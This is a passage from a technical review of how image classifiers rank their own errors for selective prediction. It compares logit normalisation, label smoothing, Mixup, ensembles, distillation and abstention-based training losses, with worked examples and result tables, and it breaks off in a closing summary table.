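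Heng and Soh also found useful information outside the logits. They scored each new input by comparing its features with those of training inputs that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly. Adding the best of these scores to the margin reduced normalised AURC further, to 0.155 for EVA and 0.187 for CLIP. These scores are also post-hoc, but they need the network's internal features and labelled training examples.

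Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, are more sceptical about post-hoc methods. They accept that temperature scaling can reorder predictions but call the effect "inherently limited". In their tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap between the actual and the perfect ordering largely unchanged.

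This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Rabanser and Papernot used temperature scaling as a calibration method and did not test logit normalisation. Their result resembles the one for VGG16, where adjusting the temperature did not improve on the MSP. They argue that a better ranking requires a score that reorders predictions, which logit normalisation does. Still, their experiments are a reason not to assume that the gain on EfficientNet-V2-XL is typical.

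### Why normalisation works on smoothed models

Xia and colleagues applied logit normalisation to the networks from their label smoothing experiments. The smoothed networks then ranked their uncertainty almost as well as networks trained on ordinary cross-entropy, for which normalisation made little difference. A user could therefore keep the small accuracy gain from smoothing and recover most of the lost ranking quality.

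Their explanation starts from their finding that, in the smoothed networks, wrong predictions had larger top logits than right ones with the same MSP. The top logit therefore contains information about errors that the MSP does not. A score that falls as the top logit rises, at a fixed MSP, would use this information to rank errors lower. Networks trained on ordinary cross-entropy lacked this information in their top logits, which would explain why they gained so little.

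Xia and colleagues proved that normalisation has this property in a simple case. If all logits are positive and not all equal, adding the same positive constant to each leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the largest normalised logit. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.73 and, with $p = 2$ and no centring, a normalised score of 0.89. Adding 1 to both leaves the MSP at 0.73 but lowers the score to 0.83.

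The proof does not cover the method as people use it, because centring the logits removes any shift they all share. Both pairs in the example become 0.5 and −0.5 after centring, so they get the same score. A shared shift also did not distinguish right from wrong predictions in these networks. In one smoothed ResNet-50, the mean of an input's logits was about 0.003 and varied very little between inputs.

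The explanation can still work if the difference lies in the few largest logits, which Xia and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives its top two classes logits of 10 and 9.5 and all the others zero. Raising only the top two by 3 increases the MSP slightly, from 0.61 to 0.62, because the other classes' small share of the probability shrinks. But with $p = 5$, the normalised score falls slightly, from 0.892 to 0.887, because the ratio of the top two logits is now closer to 1. The effect can be much larger when two predictions have the same MSP but only one has a strong competing class, as in the earlier example with scores of 1.00 and 0.89.

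Measurements on the smoothed ResNet-50 support this version. Xia and colleagues grouped test predictions with similar MSPs and found that the normalised score fell as the top logit rose in almost every group.

Cattelan and Silva's figures for EfficientNet-V2-XL, which belongs to a family trained with label smoothing, also fit the explanation. The model's largest raw logit predicted its errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.79 for VGG16. This would happen if many of the model's mistakes had large top logits. Dividing the same logit by the norm made it the best score tested on that model.

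### The disagreement over underconfidence

Cattelan and Silva concluded that overconfidence need not harm selective classification but that underconfidence might, and they named label smoothing and Mixup as likely causes of underconfidence. In their results, models with many predictions above an MSP of 0.999 tended to have a good ranking already, while models with fewer such predictions gained most from the repair. They had expected normalisation to help by lowering the scores of inputs on which a network had become too confident.

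They describe a form of underconfidence in which a model gives too much probability to very unlikely classes. Each of these classes has a tiny share, but hundreds of them together can affect the MSP. For EfficientNet-B3, they compared the combined weight of all classes ranked 100th or lower with the weight of the runner-up. In the ordinary MSP, the combined weight was about twice the runner-up's. It fell to 0.5% of the runner-up's with temperature scaling and to 2.4% with logit normalisation.

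This also explains why temperature scaling, the logit margin and logit normalisation tend to help the same models, since all three reduce the influence of the least likely classes. Cattelan and Silva argue that normalisation does this more selectively. Centring leaves most of the small logits close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the norm, whereas a temperature low enough to remove their influence can also remove that of some plausible alternatives to the predicted class.

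Xia and colleagues consider the explanation incomplete for two reasons. A model can be underconfident in the calibration sense and still rank its predictions well. Also, showing that a method ignores small logits does not explain why ignoring them should help, unless small logits affect right and wrong predictions differently.

The first objection is correct about underconfidence in general, but it doesn't refute the more specific account, because the total probability of the unlikely classes can vary from input to input, which changes the order. The second objection points to a real gap, which Xia and colleagues' own measurements help fill. When two predictions have the same MSP, the one with the smaller top logit usually has more of its remaining probability spread over unlikely classes. In the smoothed networks, correct predictions had this pattern more often. Ignoring the unlikely classes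 therefore raises correct predictions relative to wrong ones, and the two explanations largely describe the same change.

The two papers differ more over how much label smoothing explains the gains from logit normalisation. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and list neither label smoothing nor Mixup among their settings, yet logit normalisation gave the best risk-coverage curve of the methods they compared. Xia and colleagues found no gain from it for a DenseNet trained with cross-entropy on the same dataset. Label smoothing is therefore a well-supported cause of repairable rankings, but probably not the only one. Checking whether wrong predictions have larger top logits in each of the 58 models that gained would show how many fit Xia and colleagues' explanation.

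### Limits of the repair

Logit normalisation needs either all the logits or all the class probabilities. The probabilities are enough because the logarithm of each one equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and centring removes that constant. The method can't be used with a service that returns only the predicted class and its MSP.

Rounding can also destroy the information. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) gives an example from LIRICAL, a program that ranks rare diseases as possible diagnoses. For each disease, LIRICAL reports a likelihood ratio and a probability calculated from it, which rank the diseases identically. The gap between the two highest likelihood ratios was a slightly better confidence score than the highest ratio alone, but the gap between the two highest probabilities was much worse than the highest probability alone. In 28% of cases, the two highest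 probabilities were so close to 1 that the computer stored them as the same number. Xia and colleagues used double precision in their calculations to reduce numerical errors.

The method cannot help a classifier with only two classes. Centring always turns two logits into $a$ and $-a$, so the largest normalised logit is $2^{-1/p}$ for every input and the score cannot rank inputs. With two classes, the logit margin and the MSP give the same order at any temperature. Improving the ranking of a two-class model therefore requires other information, such as its internal features or a second model.

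*One Score, Two Decisions* also objects that the repair gives no way to tell in advance which models need it. Label smoothing in the training code and a small share of predictions with an MSP above 0.999 are both clues, but neither is reliable enough to replace a test on labelled data.

Improving the ranking may not improve calibration as much. In Cattelan and Silva's tests on ImageNet, the MSP had an ECE of 0.131. Tuning the temperature for likelihood reduced this to 0.030, but tuning it for AURC reduced it only to 0.104. Calculating the MSP from normalised logits gave an ECE of 0.108, but the results varied widely, and in some cases calibration was worse than with the original MSP.

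The largest normalised logit lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability. To get a meaningful probability without changing the ranking, one can use held-out data to fit a strictly increasing function from the normalised score to the chance of being right. Histogram binning, a common calibration method that replaces all scores in an interval with one value, is unsuitable here. As Rabanser and Papernot point out, it creates ties, and the choice among tied predictions is then effectively random.

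Some errors still have high confidence scores after the repair. In one of Xia and colleagues' street scenes, normalisation lowered the smoothed network's confidence in mistakes along the edges of objects, but a large area of wrongly labelled pixels stayed among its most confident predictions. The network trained on ordinary cross-entropy was also confident about much of this area. Normalisation can recover information that the MSP misses, but the smoothed network's logits apparently contained little information about this mistake.

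## The case for training or building better confidence directly

A post-hoc method that uses only the logits cannot rank a correct prediction above a wrong one if the network produces the same logits for both. Improving the ranking then requires either new information, such as the network's internal features or the outputs of other networks, or a training objective that makes the logits more informative. Rabanser and Papernot argue for this view by measuring the gap between a model's ranking and the best possible ordering of its own predictions, and by examining which changes reduce it.

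### The gap to a perfect ordering

If a model with accuracy $a$ ranks its predictions perfectly, it makes no errors up to coverage $a$ and adds only errors after that, so its selective accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. Rabanser and Papernot define the gap $\Delta(c)$ as this best value minus the model's actual selective accuracy. The gap averaged over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

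They prove that, with high probability, the gap measured on a test set is no larger than a sum of four terms:

$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{capacity}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{sampling}}$$

| Term | What it measures | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | How often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels |
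| Limited capacity | How much less often the model is right on those inputs than the best possible classifier | A larger model |
| Ranking error | The accuracy lost by not accepting the inputs on which the model is most likely to be right | Ensembles, or scores that use internal features |
| Sampling noise | Chance variation in a test set of $n$ cases, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | More test data |

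The table follows their verbal description of the capacity term. The formula they print for two classes, 0 and 1, is zero whenever the model predicts class 1. They also add an allowance for imperfect optimisation and for data that change after training.

The terms overlap, as the earlier example of Chow's rule shows. The most likely class had a true probability of 0.9 on half of all inputs and 0.7 on the other half, and the best possible classifier was right 80% of the time. At 50% coverage, one can compare accepting half the inputs at random with accepting the 0.9 half:

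| Quantity, in percentage points | Random half | The 0.9 half |
|---|---|---|
| Selective accuracy | 80 | 90 |
| Actual gap | 20 | 10 |
| Label noise | 20 | 10 |
| Limited capacity | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking error | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of the terms | 30 | 10 |

The better ranking removes the ranking term, but it also halves the noise term, because the accepted inputs are less noisy. The sum falls by 20 points and the gap by only 10. In general, the noise and capacity terms add up to the selective risk, which is always at least as large as the gap. The inequality would therefore hold without the ranking term, so nobody can use it to work out each term's share of a measured gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that the terms interact, for instance because a larger network often ranks its errors better too.

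Their proof first splits the gap exactly into the ranking error and the part that would remain if the confidence score were the true chance of being right. In the example, each part is 10 points for the random half. It follows from the split that, while the predictions stay fixed, only reordering them can reduce the gap. A large gap also does not prove that the score is poor, because even a perfect score leaves a gap when the labels are noisy. Calculating the two parts for a real model would require the true chance of error on each input, which ordinary datasets with one label per image do not provide.

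### Results on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four approaches on a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet-50. They used the MSP, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (a method that adds an abstention output) and an ensemble of five separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis, gives the average gap and the calibration error:

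| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

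Temperature scaling barely changed the gap, whereas the ensembles reduced it by 16% to 24% and self-adaptive training by 6% to 15%. Replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 reduced it by 62%, with plain MSP as the score, so someone starting from a weak model would gain far more from a better network than from any of these methods. Moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50, however, helped less than ensembling did.

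The average gap also tends to be smaller when a model makes fewer errors, and averaging several networks usually improves accuracy, so some of the ensembles' advantage may come from better predictions. The same caution applies to Rabanser and Papernot's small test on two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the average gap fell from 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version, but accuracy also rose from 59.6% to 74.5%.

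They also tested whether a network's features contain information about errors that its MSP doesn't capture. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images, then trained a small second network on the rest to predict the ResNet's mistakes from its 512 last-layer features. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over the MSP grew substantially during training, with or without temperature scaling, but it stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and for the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs in 196 classes, the advantage was consistently small only for the ensemble.

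This supports the claim that the network contains better information. It is weaker evidence about ranking than it looks, because Rabanser and Papernot scored the predictions by squared error. A second network can lower its squared error just by correcting the first network's overconfidence, without changing how any predictions are ranked.

### Training a model to abstain

Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet, from 2019, gives the network a selection head, an additional output $g_i$ between 0 and 1 that indicates whether to answer on input $i$. If $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy on that input, $\bar{g}$ the average selection value and $c$ the coverage the user wants, the main loss is

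$$\frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \bar{g})^2$$

The fraction is the average loss on the inputs that the head selects. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises the network for selecting too few inputs. Suppose four inputs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and the target coverage is 75%. Selecting all four gives an average loss of 0.9, while dropping the last gives 0.2 and still meets the target. A separate output is trained on every input, so the network still learns from those the head rejects.

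Deep Gamblers, which Liu and colleagues published in the same year, treats classification as betting. The network divides its stake between the $K$ classes and an extra abstention output, whose share $\pi_0$ it keeps whatever happens. A bet on the correct class pays $o$ times the stake. The loss is

$$-\ln\left(\pi_y + \frac{\pi_0}{o}\right)$$

With three or more classes and a payoff of 2, the loss is lowest when the network holds back $2(1-q)$ of its stake, where $q$ is the true probability of the most likely class. That is 0.2 when $q$ is 0.9 and 0.6 when $q$ is 0.7. When $q$ is 0.5 or less, the network should hold back everything. A network that fitted this loss perfectly would therefore rank inputs with $q$ above 0.5 exactly as Chow's rule does, but so would one that fitted ordinary cross-entropy perfectly. Any advantage of the gambling loss must come from how real networks fall short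 of a perfect fit.

Self-adaptive training, from Huang and colleagues (2020), also adds an abstention output, but changes the targets during training. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training example. If that average gives the labelled class a probability of 0.6, the new target is 0.6 for the label and 0.4 for abstention. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) explains that the abstention part starts late so that the network can first learn the ordinary classes. Rabanser and Papernot switched it on halfway through training. Unlike label smoothing, self-adaptive training softens the targets most for examples that are hard for the network, so its targets contain information about difficulty.

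There is good evidence that the success of such methods does not come from their abstention outputs. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) kept the trained networks but replaced their selection mechanisms with a ranking based on the classifier's own class scores. This gave better results at every coverage and on every dataset they tested, with no extra computation. They concluded that the methods had succeeded by training classifiers that generalise better.

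One possible reason is that SelectiveNet's loss trains the head to divide inputs into accepted and rejected groups at one target coverage, and the order within each group has little effect on the loss. A user who later moves the threshold relies on that order. Training still has a role, since the modified losses produced the better classifiers, but anyone who uses such a loss should also test the MSP of the resulting network before trusting its selection head.

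Feng and colleagues improved the results further by adding a penalty on the entropy of the predictions. This penalty favours concentrated probabilities, while the extra term in label smoothing favours spread-out ones. The improvement fits the evidence, from separate experiments, that label smoothing harms selective classification. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes the combination of SelectiveNet's loss, the entropy penalty and the MSP score in its comparison.

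Another approach trains a separate model to predict the classifier's mistakes. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is difficult when the classifier gets almost every training example right, because few mistakes remain to learn from. Some methods therefore train the classifier on half of the data and look for its errors on the other half. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* warns that splitting the data can make the classifier worse when data are scarce, and that the result then depends partly on how the data were split.

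### Training the ranking itself

Moon and colleagues (2020) found a way to learn from mistakes that a network no longer makes. Their method records how often the network has classified each training example correctly so far. An example that it got right from the start is probably easier than one that it learned only near the end, even if it now gets both right. The method then adds a penalty for pairs of examples whose confidence doesn't match this history. If $r_i$ is the share of past attempts that were correct and $g_i$ the current confidence, the penalty for a pair with $r_i > r_j$ is

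$$\max\bigl(0,\; (r_i - r_j) - (g_i - g_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose the network has classified one example correctly 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and now gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.85. Their rates of correct classification differby 0.4 but their confidences differ by only 0.1, so the penalty is 0.3. The penalty falls to zero once the first confidence is at least 0.4 higher than the second. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss directly compares examples with one another, as ranking requires. Using this loss assumes that examples learned late resemble the new inputs on which the network will fail.

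A loss can also target AURC, which gives confident errors more weight than less confident ones. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues express population AURC as a weighted error. For a large dataset, each input's weight is $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of inputs with higher confidence. The error count has no useful gradient for training, but the same weights can be applied to cross-entropy. Training then focuses on confident mistakes, if the model still makes any on the training set.

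Zhu and colleagues changed the optimisation to look for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. They reasoned that a good confidence score needs a wide margin between correct and wrong predictions, and that a prediction with a wide margin is hard to overturn by disturbing the weights. A model at a flat minimum should therefore separate the two well. They combined two existing techniques for finding flat minima, sharpness-aware minimisation and averaging the weights from different points in training. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.938, so the share of pairs in which a wrong prediction outranked a correct one fell by about a third.

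Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that a network's error ranking easily overfits during training. The rising cross-entropy in Guo and colleagues' experiments is less direct evidence of this, because general overconfidence alone could have caused it. The finding is a reason not to choose checkpoints by accuracy. It is also another reason to expect flat minima to help, since they are a known remedy for overfitting.

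The vision transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimisation were among the best rankers in Galil and colleagues' survey, which fits this account. But other transformers ranked their errors about as well without it. Xia and colleagues also used sharpness-aware minimisation for their small transformer, and label smoothing still damaged its ranking. Searching for flat minima may help, but it does not prevent other training choices from damaging the ranking.

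### Ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights, and uses the average both to predict and to rank. Suppose one network gives an MSP of 0.9 to each of two inputs. Four other networks also give the predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the first input, but only 0.5 on the second, which lowers the second average to 0.58. If the original network's logits are identical for both inputs, no formula applied to them could produce this difference, so the disagreement between networks adds new information.

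Five networks take about five times as much computing power to train and run as one of them, which may rule them out on a phone or in a system that must respond immediately. But the fair comparison is often with one larger network. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, five ResNet-18s had a smaller gap than a single WideResNet-50 (0.026 against 0.031) and fewer weights in total (about 56 million against 67 million).

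Using checkpoints from a single training run takes less compute than training several networks. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these intermediate models disagree with the final prediction, and reports better results than earlier methods on standard tests. The method doesn't change the architecture or the loss, so it also works with an existing training recipe if the checkpoints were saved. However, it still has to run the stored checkpoints on every new input.

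The most recent large comparison gives ensembles qualified support. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a software package for uncertainty methods, tested a wide range of them on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, averaging over three runs. The single ordinary network was "highly competitive". The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in quite different mathematical forms, and Hofman and colleagues attribute the better results more to how the ensembles were built than to the choice of form.

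Hofman and colleagues measure the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, which equals one minus AURC and so rewards accuracy as well as ranking. They also tested ensembles in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which images people should label next. On CIFAR-10, ensembles given randomly chosen images did as well as a single network that chose images by its margin between classes. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of the ensembles' advantage in that task to better predictions.

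Evidential deep learning is designed to provide similar information with one network. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and the predicted probability is that number's share of the total. Outputs of 8, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as 80, 10 and 10, but the larger total is meant to indicate more evidence. On ImageNet, both evidential methods that Hofman and colleagues tested did consistently worse than the ordinary network.

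In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidential loss with simpler ones that depend only on the predicted probabilities. On a dataset of short spoken commands, selective prediction worked about as well as before. They also proved that an ordinary softmax classifier belongs to this simpler family, with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. Their results give no reason to expect the more elaborate loss to rank errors better.

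These findings agree with an earlier large-scale study by Jaeger and colleagues (2023), which Rabanser and Papernot cite for the conclusion that the MSP is often hard to beat. Simple post-hoc scores easily beat it on EfficientNet-V2-XL, however, so the conclusion is more plausible for networks whose training did not impair the MSP's ability to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Where training did impair it, a new method that beats the MSP may only be correcting that problem, so a convincing test would compare the method with logit normalisation and with an ordinary cross-entropy network of similar accuracy.

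## Whether other training techniques do the same

Several techniques that raise accuracy, including label smoothing and mixup, soften the training targets. Mixup clearly weakened error ranking on CIFAR-10 but barely did so on CIFAR-100. Soft targets alone can't explain the harm, because knowledge distillation also uses them and models trained with it usually rank their errors better.

### Mixup and CutMix

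Mixup trains a network on blends of two randomly chosen examples. If the images are $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their targets are $y_i$ and $y_j$, the new example is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% lorry has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "lorry". The mixing share $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(a, a)$ distribution. With $a = 0.2$, most blends look almost like one of the two originals, while $a = 1$ makes every share equally likely. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and splits the target in proportion to area, so a lorry patch covering 30% of a cat photograph gives the same targets.

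Unlike label smoothing, both techniques change the image to match the target. But the target still doesn't reflect how hard the original images were. A sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one both get 0.7 for "cat" if each makes up 70% of its mixed image.

Mixup and CutMix usually raise average accuracy, which can hide losses in individual classes. In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Mixup lowered recall, the share of a class's images classified correctly, in 332 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and CutMix lowered it in 225. These figures don't show whether the models also became worse at giving wrong predictions lower confidence than correct ones.

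### Calibration methods compared on error ranking

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues tested whether training methods known to improve calibration also help identify errors. They used a 110-layer ResNet, a WideResNet, a DenseNet and a ConvMixer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 200 epochs with the same optimiser and schedule, and averaged three runs per method. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues repeated much of the comparison on the first three networks and also reported accuracy.

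One of the methods was focal loss, which replaces cross-entropy with

$$-(1-\pi_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln \pi_y$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the probability of the labelled class. The first factor shrinks the loss on examples that the network already classifies confidently. With $\gamma = 2$, an example keeps 25% of its usual loss when $\pi_y$ is 0.5, but only 1% when $\pi_y$ is 0.9.

The table gives the 2024 results on CIFAR-10, with the MSP as the confidence score:

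| Training | ResNet accuracy | ResNet AUROC | WideResNet accuracy | WideResNet AUROC | DenseNet accuracy | DenseNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 94.30% | 0.901 | 95.91% | 0.931 | 94.78% | 0.931 |
| Mixup | 94.69% | 0.862 | 96.71% | 0.908 | 94.92% | 0.899 |
| Label smoothing | 93.86% | 0.814 | 95.92% | 0.836 | 94.56% | 0.828 |
| Focal loss | 93.87% | 0.907 | 95.98% | 0.922 | 94.29% | 0.927 |

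Mixup is a clearer example here than label smoothing of accuracy improving while ranking gets worse. It gave the highest accuracy on all three networks but a lower AUROC than ordinary training. On the WideResNet it removed about a fifth of the errors, but AURC still rose from 0.0048 to 0.0053 because the weaker ranking outweighed the gain in accuracy. Label smoothing harmed the ranking far more, but it barely changed accuracy on the WideResNet and lowered it on the other two networks.

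On CIFAR-100, Mixup lowered AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.009. It also raised accuracy by roughly one to two points, so AURC improved slightly on two networks and hardly changed on the third. Label smoothing still lowered AUROC on all three networks, by 0.007 to 0.025. Zhu and colleagues also report that popular calibration methods often harmed error ranking on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

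Focal loss can improve calibration without making ranking much worse. It reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.057, while AUROC fell only from 0.849 to 0.846. Temperature scaling, applied to networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, lowered AUROC slightly on both CIFAR datasets. Galil and colleagues similarly found in their survey that temperature scaling tended to harm models that needed a temperature above 1, as overconfident networks like these generally do.

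Zhu and colleagues think that methods such as Mixup and label smoothing lower confidence on all examples and so erase information about which ones are hard. In their ResNet, both methods reduced the overall ECE but increased the ECE measured on correct predictions alone. That increase shows only that confidence in correct answers fell, because any confidence below 1 counts as an error when every prediction is right. Ranking gets worse only if confidence in wrong answers falls less.

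Their theoretical argument is more useful. They split the loss that a better model could remove into calibration loss and grouping loss. Grouping loss arises when predictions have the same confidence but different true chances of being right. The earlier model, which gave every prediction a confidence of 0.8 when the true chances were 0.9 and 0.7, has no calibration loss. Its grouping loss is about 0.03, measured by cross-entropy on whether each prediction is right. A training method can therefore improve calibration while increasing grouping loss. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern with label smoothing among predictions with a confidence of about 0.95.

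Methods for detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes also made the ranking worse. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training, lowered the ResNet's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.849 to 0.796. Normalising logits after training can improve a network's ranking, but this result shows that doing so during training may not. Zhu and colleagues point out that detecting misclassifications and detecting unfamiliar classes need different scores. An image halfway between "cat" and "dog" is likely to be misclassified even though both classes are familiar, while an image of a new class may lie far from the boundary between them.

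Longer training can also raise accuracy while making uncertainty ranking worse. When Zhu and colleagues tracked a ResNet during training on CIFAR-10, test accuracy kept rising in the last phase while AUROC fell. Stopping earlier would have given a better ranking but much lower accuracy. Longer training raised accuracy more than any other single change in PyTorch's revised ResNet-50 recipe, but the CIFAR-10 result is not enough to tell whether it also worsened that model's ranking.

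### Calibration gains from Mixup and losses in ensembles

The case for using Mixup to improve confidence goes back to Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), who found in *On Mixup Training* that it improved calibration on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and on text classification, where they blended the numerical representations of words. They recommended it for tasks in which predictive uncertainty matters.

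To find out why it worked, they blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the nearer original. This did not give the same calibration benefit, so the soft targets were an important part of the effect. ECE was lowest when $a$, which controls the amount of blending, was between 0.2 and 0.4. It rose at higher values because the networks became underconfident.

In a 2022 comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that Mixup improved calibration and worsened ranking in the same networks. On CIFAR-10, it improved the ResNet's calibration, lowering ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, but worsened its ranking, lowering AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Thulasidasan and colleagues' recommendation therefore suits someone who needs meaningful probabilities more than someone who needs to reject errors.

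Even the calibration benefit can disappear in an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and combined Mixup with three kinds of ensemble. Accuracy improved each time, but calibration got worse. Averaging and Mixup both lower confidence, so together they made the ensembles underconfident. Label smoothing caused the same problem, especially at levels of 0.2 or more.

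The effect was much smaller on ImageNet. Adding Mixup to an ensemble of four ResNet-50s that shared most of their weights raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and ECE from 0.020 to 0.021. Wen and colleagues then applied Mixup only to classes where the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, hard classes such as cats and dogs got Mixup in more than 80% of epochs, and easy ones such as cars and ships in fewer than 10%. On ImageNet, this version had 77.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.015.

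These experiments measured only calibration. An ensemble can be worse calibrated than a single network but still rank its errors better, as in the cervical screening study. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to check the probabilities of an ensemble trained on soft targets, but not evidence that it ranks its errors badly.

### Distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student network usually learns from both the ordinary labels and a teacher network's output probabilities. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of released ImageNet models that they describe as identical except for one training technique. Distillation almost always improved AUROC, and it improved both AUROC and ECE more than the other techniques compared, including adversarial training and pretraining on a larger dataset. Students often did better even when their teachers were much worse on both measures.

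Distillation also changed how uncertainty ranking varied with accuracy. Among the XCiT transformers, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.60 with distillation, compared with −0.68 without it.

These pairs provide stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but weaker evidence than new training runs designed to test this. The "distillation" category included several methods, one of which also used pretraining, although pretraining alone made little difference to AUROC.

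One likely reason for the difference from label smoothing is that a teacher's targets vary with the image. Let $q$ be the true class probabilities for an image, $t$ the teacher's probabilities and $w$ the weight on the teacher. Averaged over the labels the image could have, the student's target is

$$(1-w)\,q + w\,t$$

Label smoothing is the special case in which $t$ is $1/K$ for every class of every image, so it only shrinks the differences in $q$. A teacher can restore some of those differences or add ones that a single label per image doesn't contain.

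In the earlier example of two predictions with the same MSP but a 95% and a 40% chance of being right, label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduced the difference between their gradients from 0.55 to 0.495. If we instead give the same weight to a teacher that assigns the two predicted classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the difference falls only to 0.535. The teacher's probabilities are inaccurate but still distinguish the two images, which may help explain how a student can learn from a poorly calibrated teacher.

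This explanation is a hypothesis. Galil and colleagues say that why distillation works is perhaps the most interesting question their survey leaves open. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) supports part of the hypothesis with evidence that students do better when the teacher's predictions are more varied. But the same paper interprets Mixup as another way to make labels more diverse, and Mixup weakened the ranking on CIFAR-10. If the hypothesis is right, the targets must vary with the difficulty of the image, and variety alone is not enough.

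CS-KD is a form of self-distillation that penalises a network for giving different predictions to different images of the same class. Its targets come from a network, but it discourages differences that could separate an easy image of a cat from a hard one. In the 2022 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, CS-KD lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 for all four networks, by 0.040 to 0.051. This fits the hypothesis, although CS-KD differs from ordinary distillation in other ways too. Shuffling the teacher's outputs among images of the same class would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the targets equally soft but remove their link to individual images.

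The hypothesis doesn't explain everything. When the teacher was the student's own network before pruning, the student seemed to improve on only one of the two measures, AUROC or ECE. Teachers can also pass on confident mistakes. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) proposes training teachers to be less certain only where they lack knowledge, instead of softening every prediction, as label smoothing does.

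### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports further cases in which accuracy under attack rose but error ranking did not improve. One case compares standard adversarial training with IKL-AT, a newer method that keeps predictions similar before and after an attack. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and four kinds of data augmentation, IKL-AT had higher accuracy (69.90% against 68.05%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85; lower is better).

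The difference is easiest to see on clean images with basic augmentation, where accuracy was 85.0% for IKL-AT and 85.1% for standard adversarial training. Their AUGRCs of 3.48 and 2.79 imply AUROCs of about 0.81 and 0.87. Because the accuracies were almost equal, nearly all of the AUGRC gap must come from ranking.

Poor ranking severely limits how many predictions a user can accept under attack. With AugMix, an augmentation that combines several distortions, three of the stronger existing methods could classify only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping selective risk at 5%.

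The main comparison includes no network trained without attacks, so it shows that adversarial methods differ from one another but doesn't show that adversarial training harms ranking. It also concerns accuracy under attack more than top-1 accuracy on ordinary images.

### Strength of the evidence by technique

| Technique | Effect on error ranking | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Worse | Controlled training runs |
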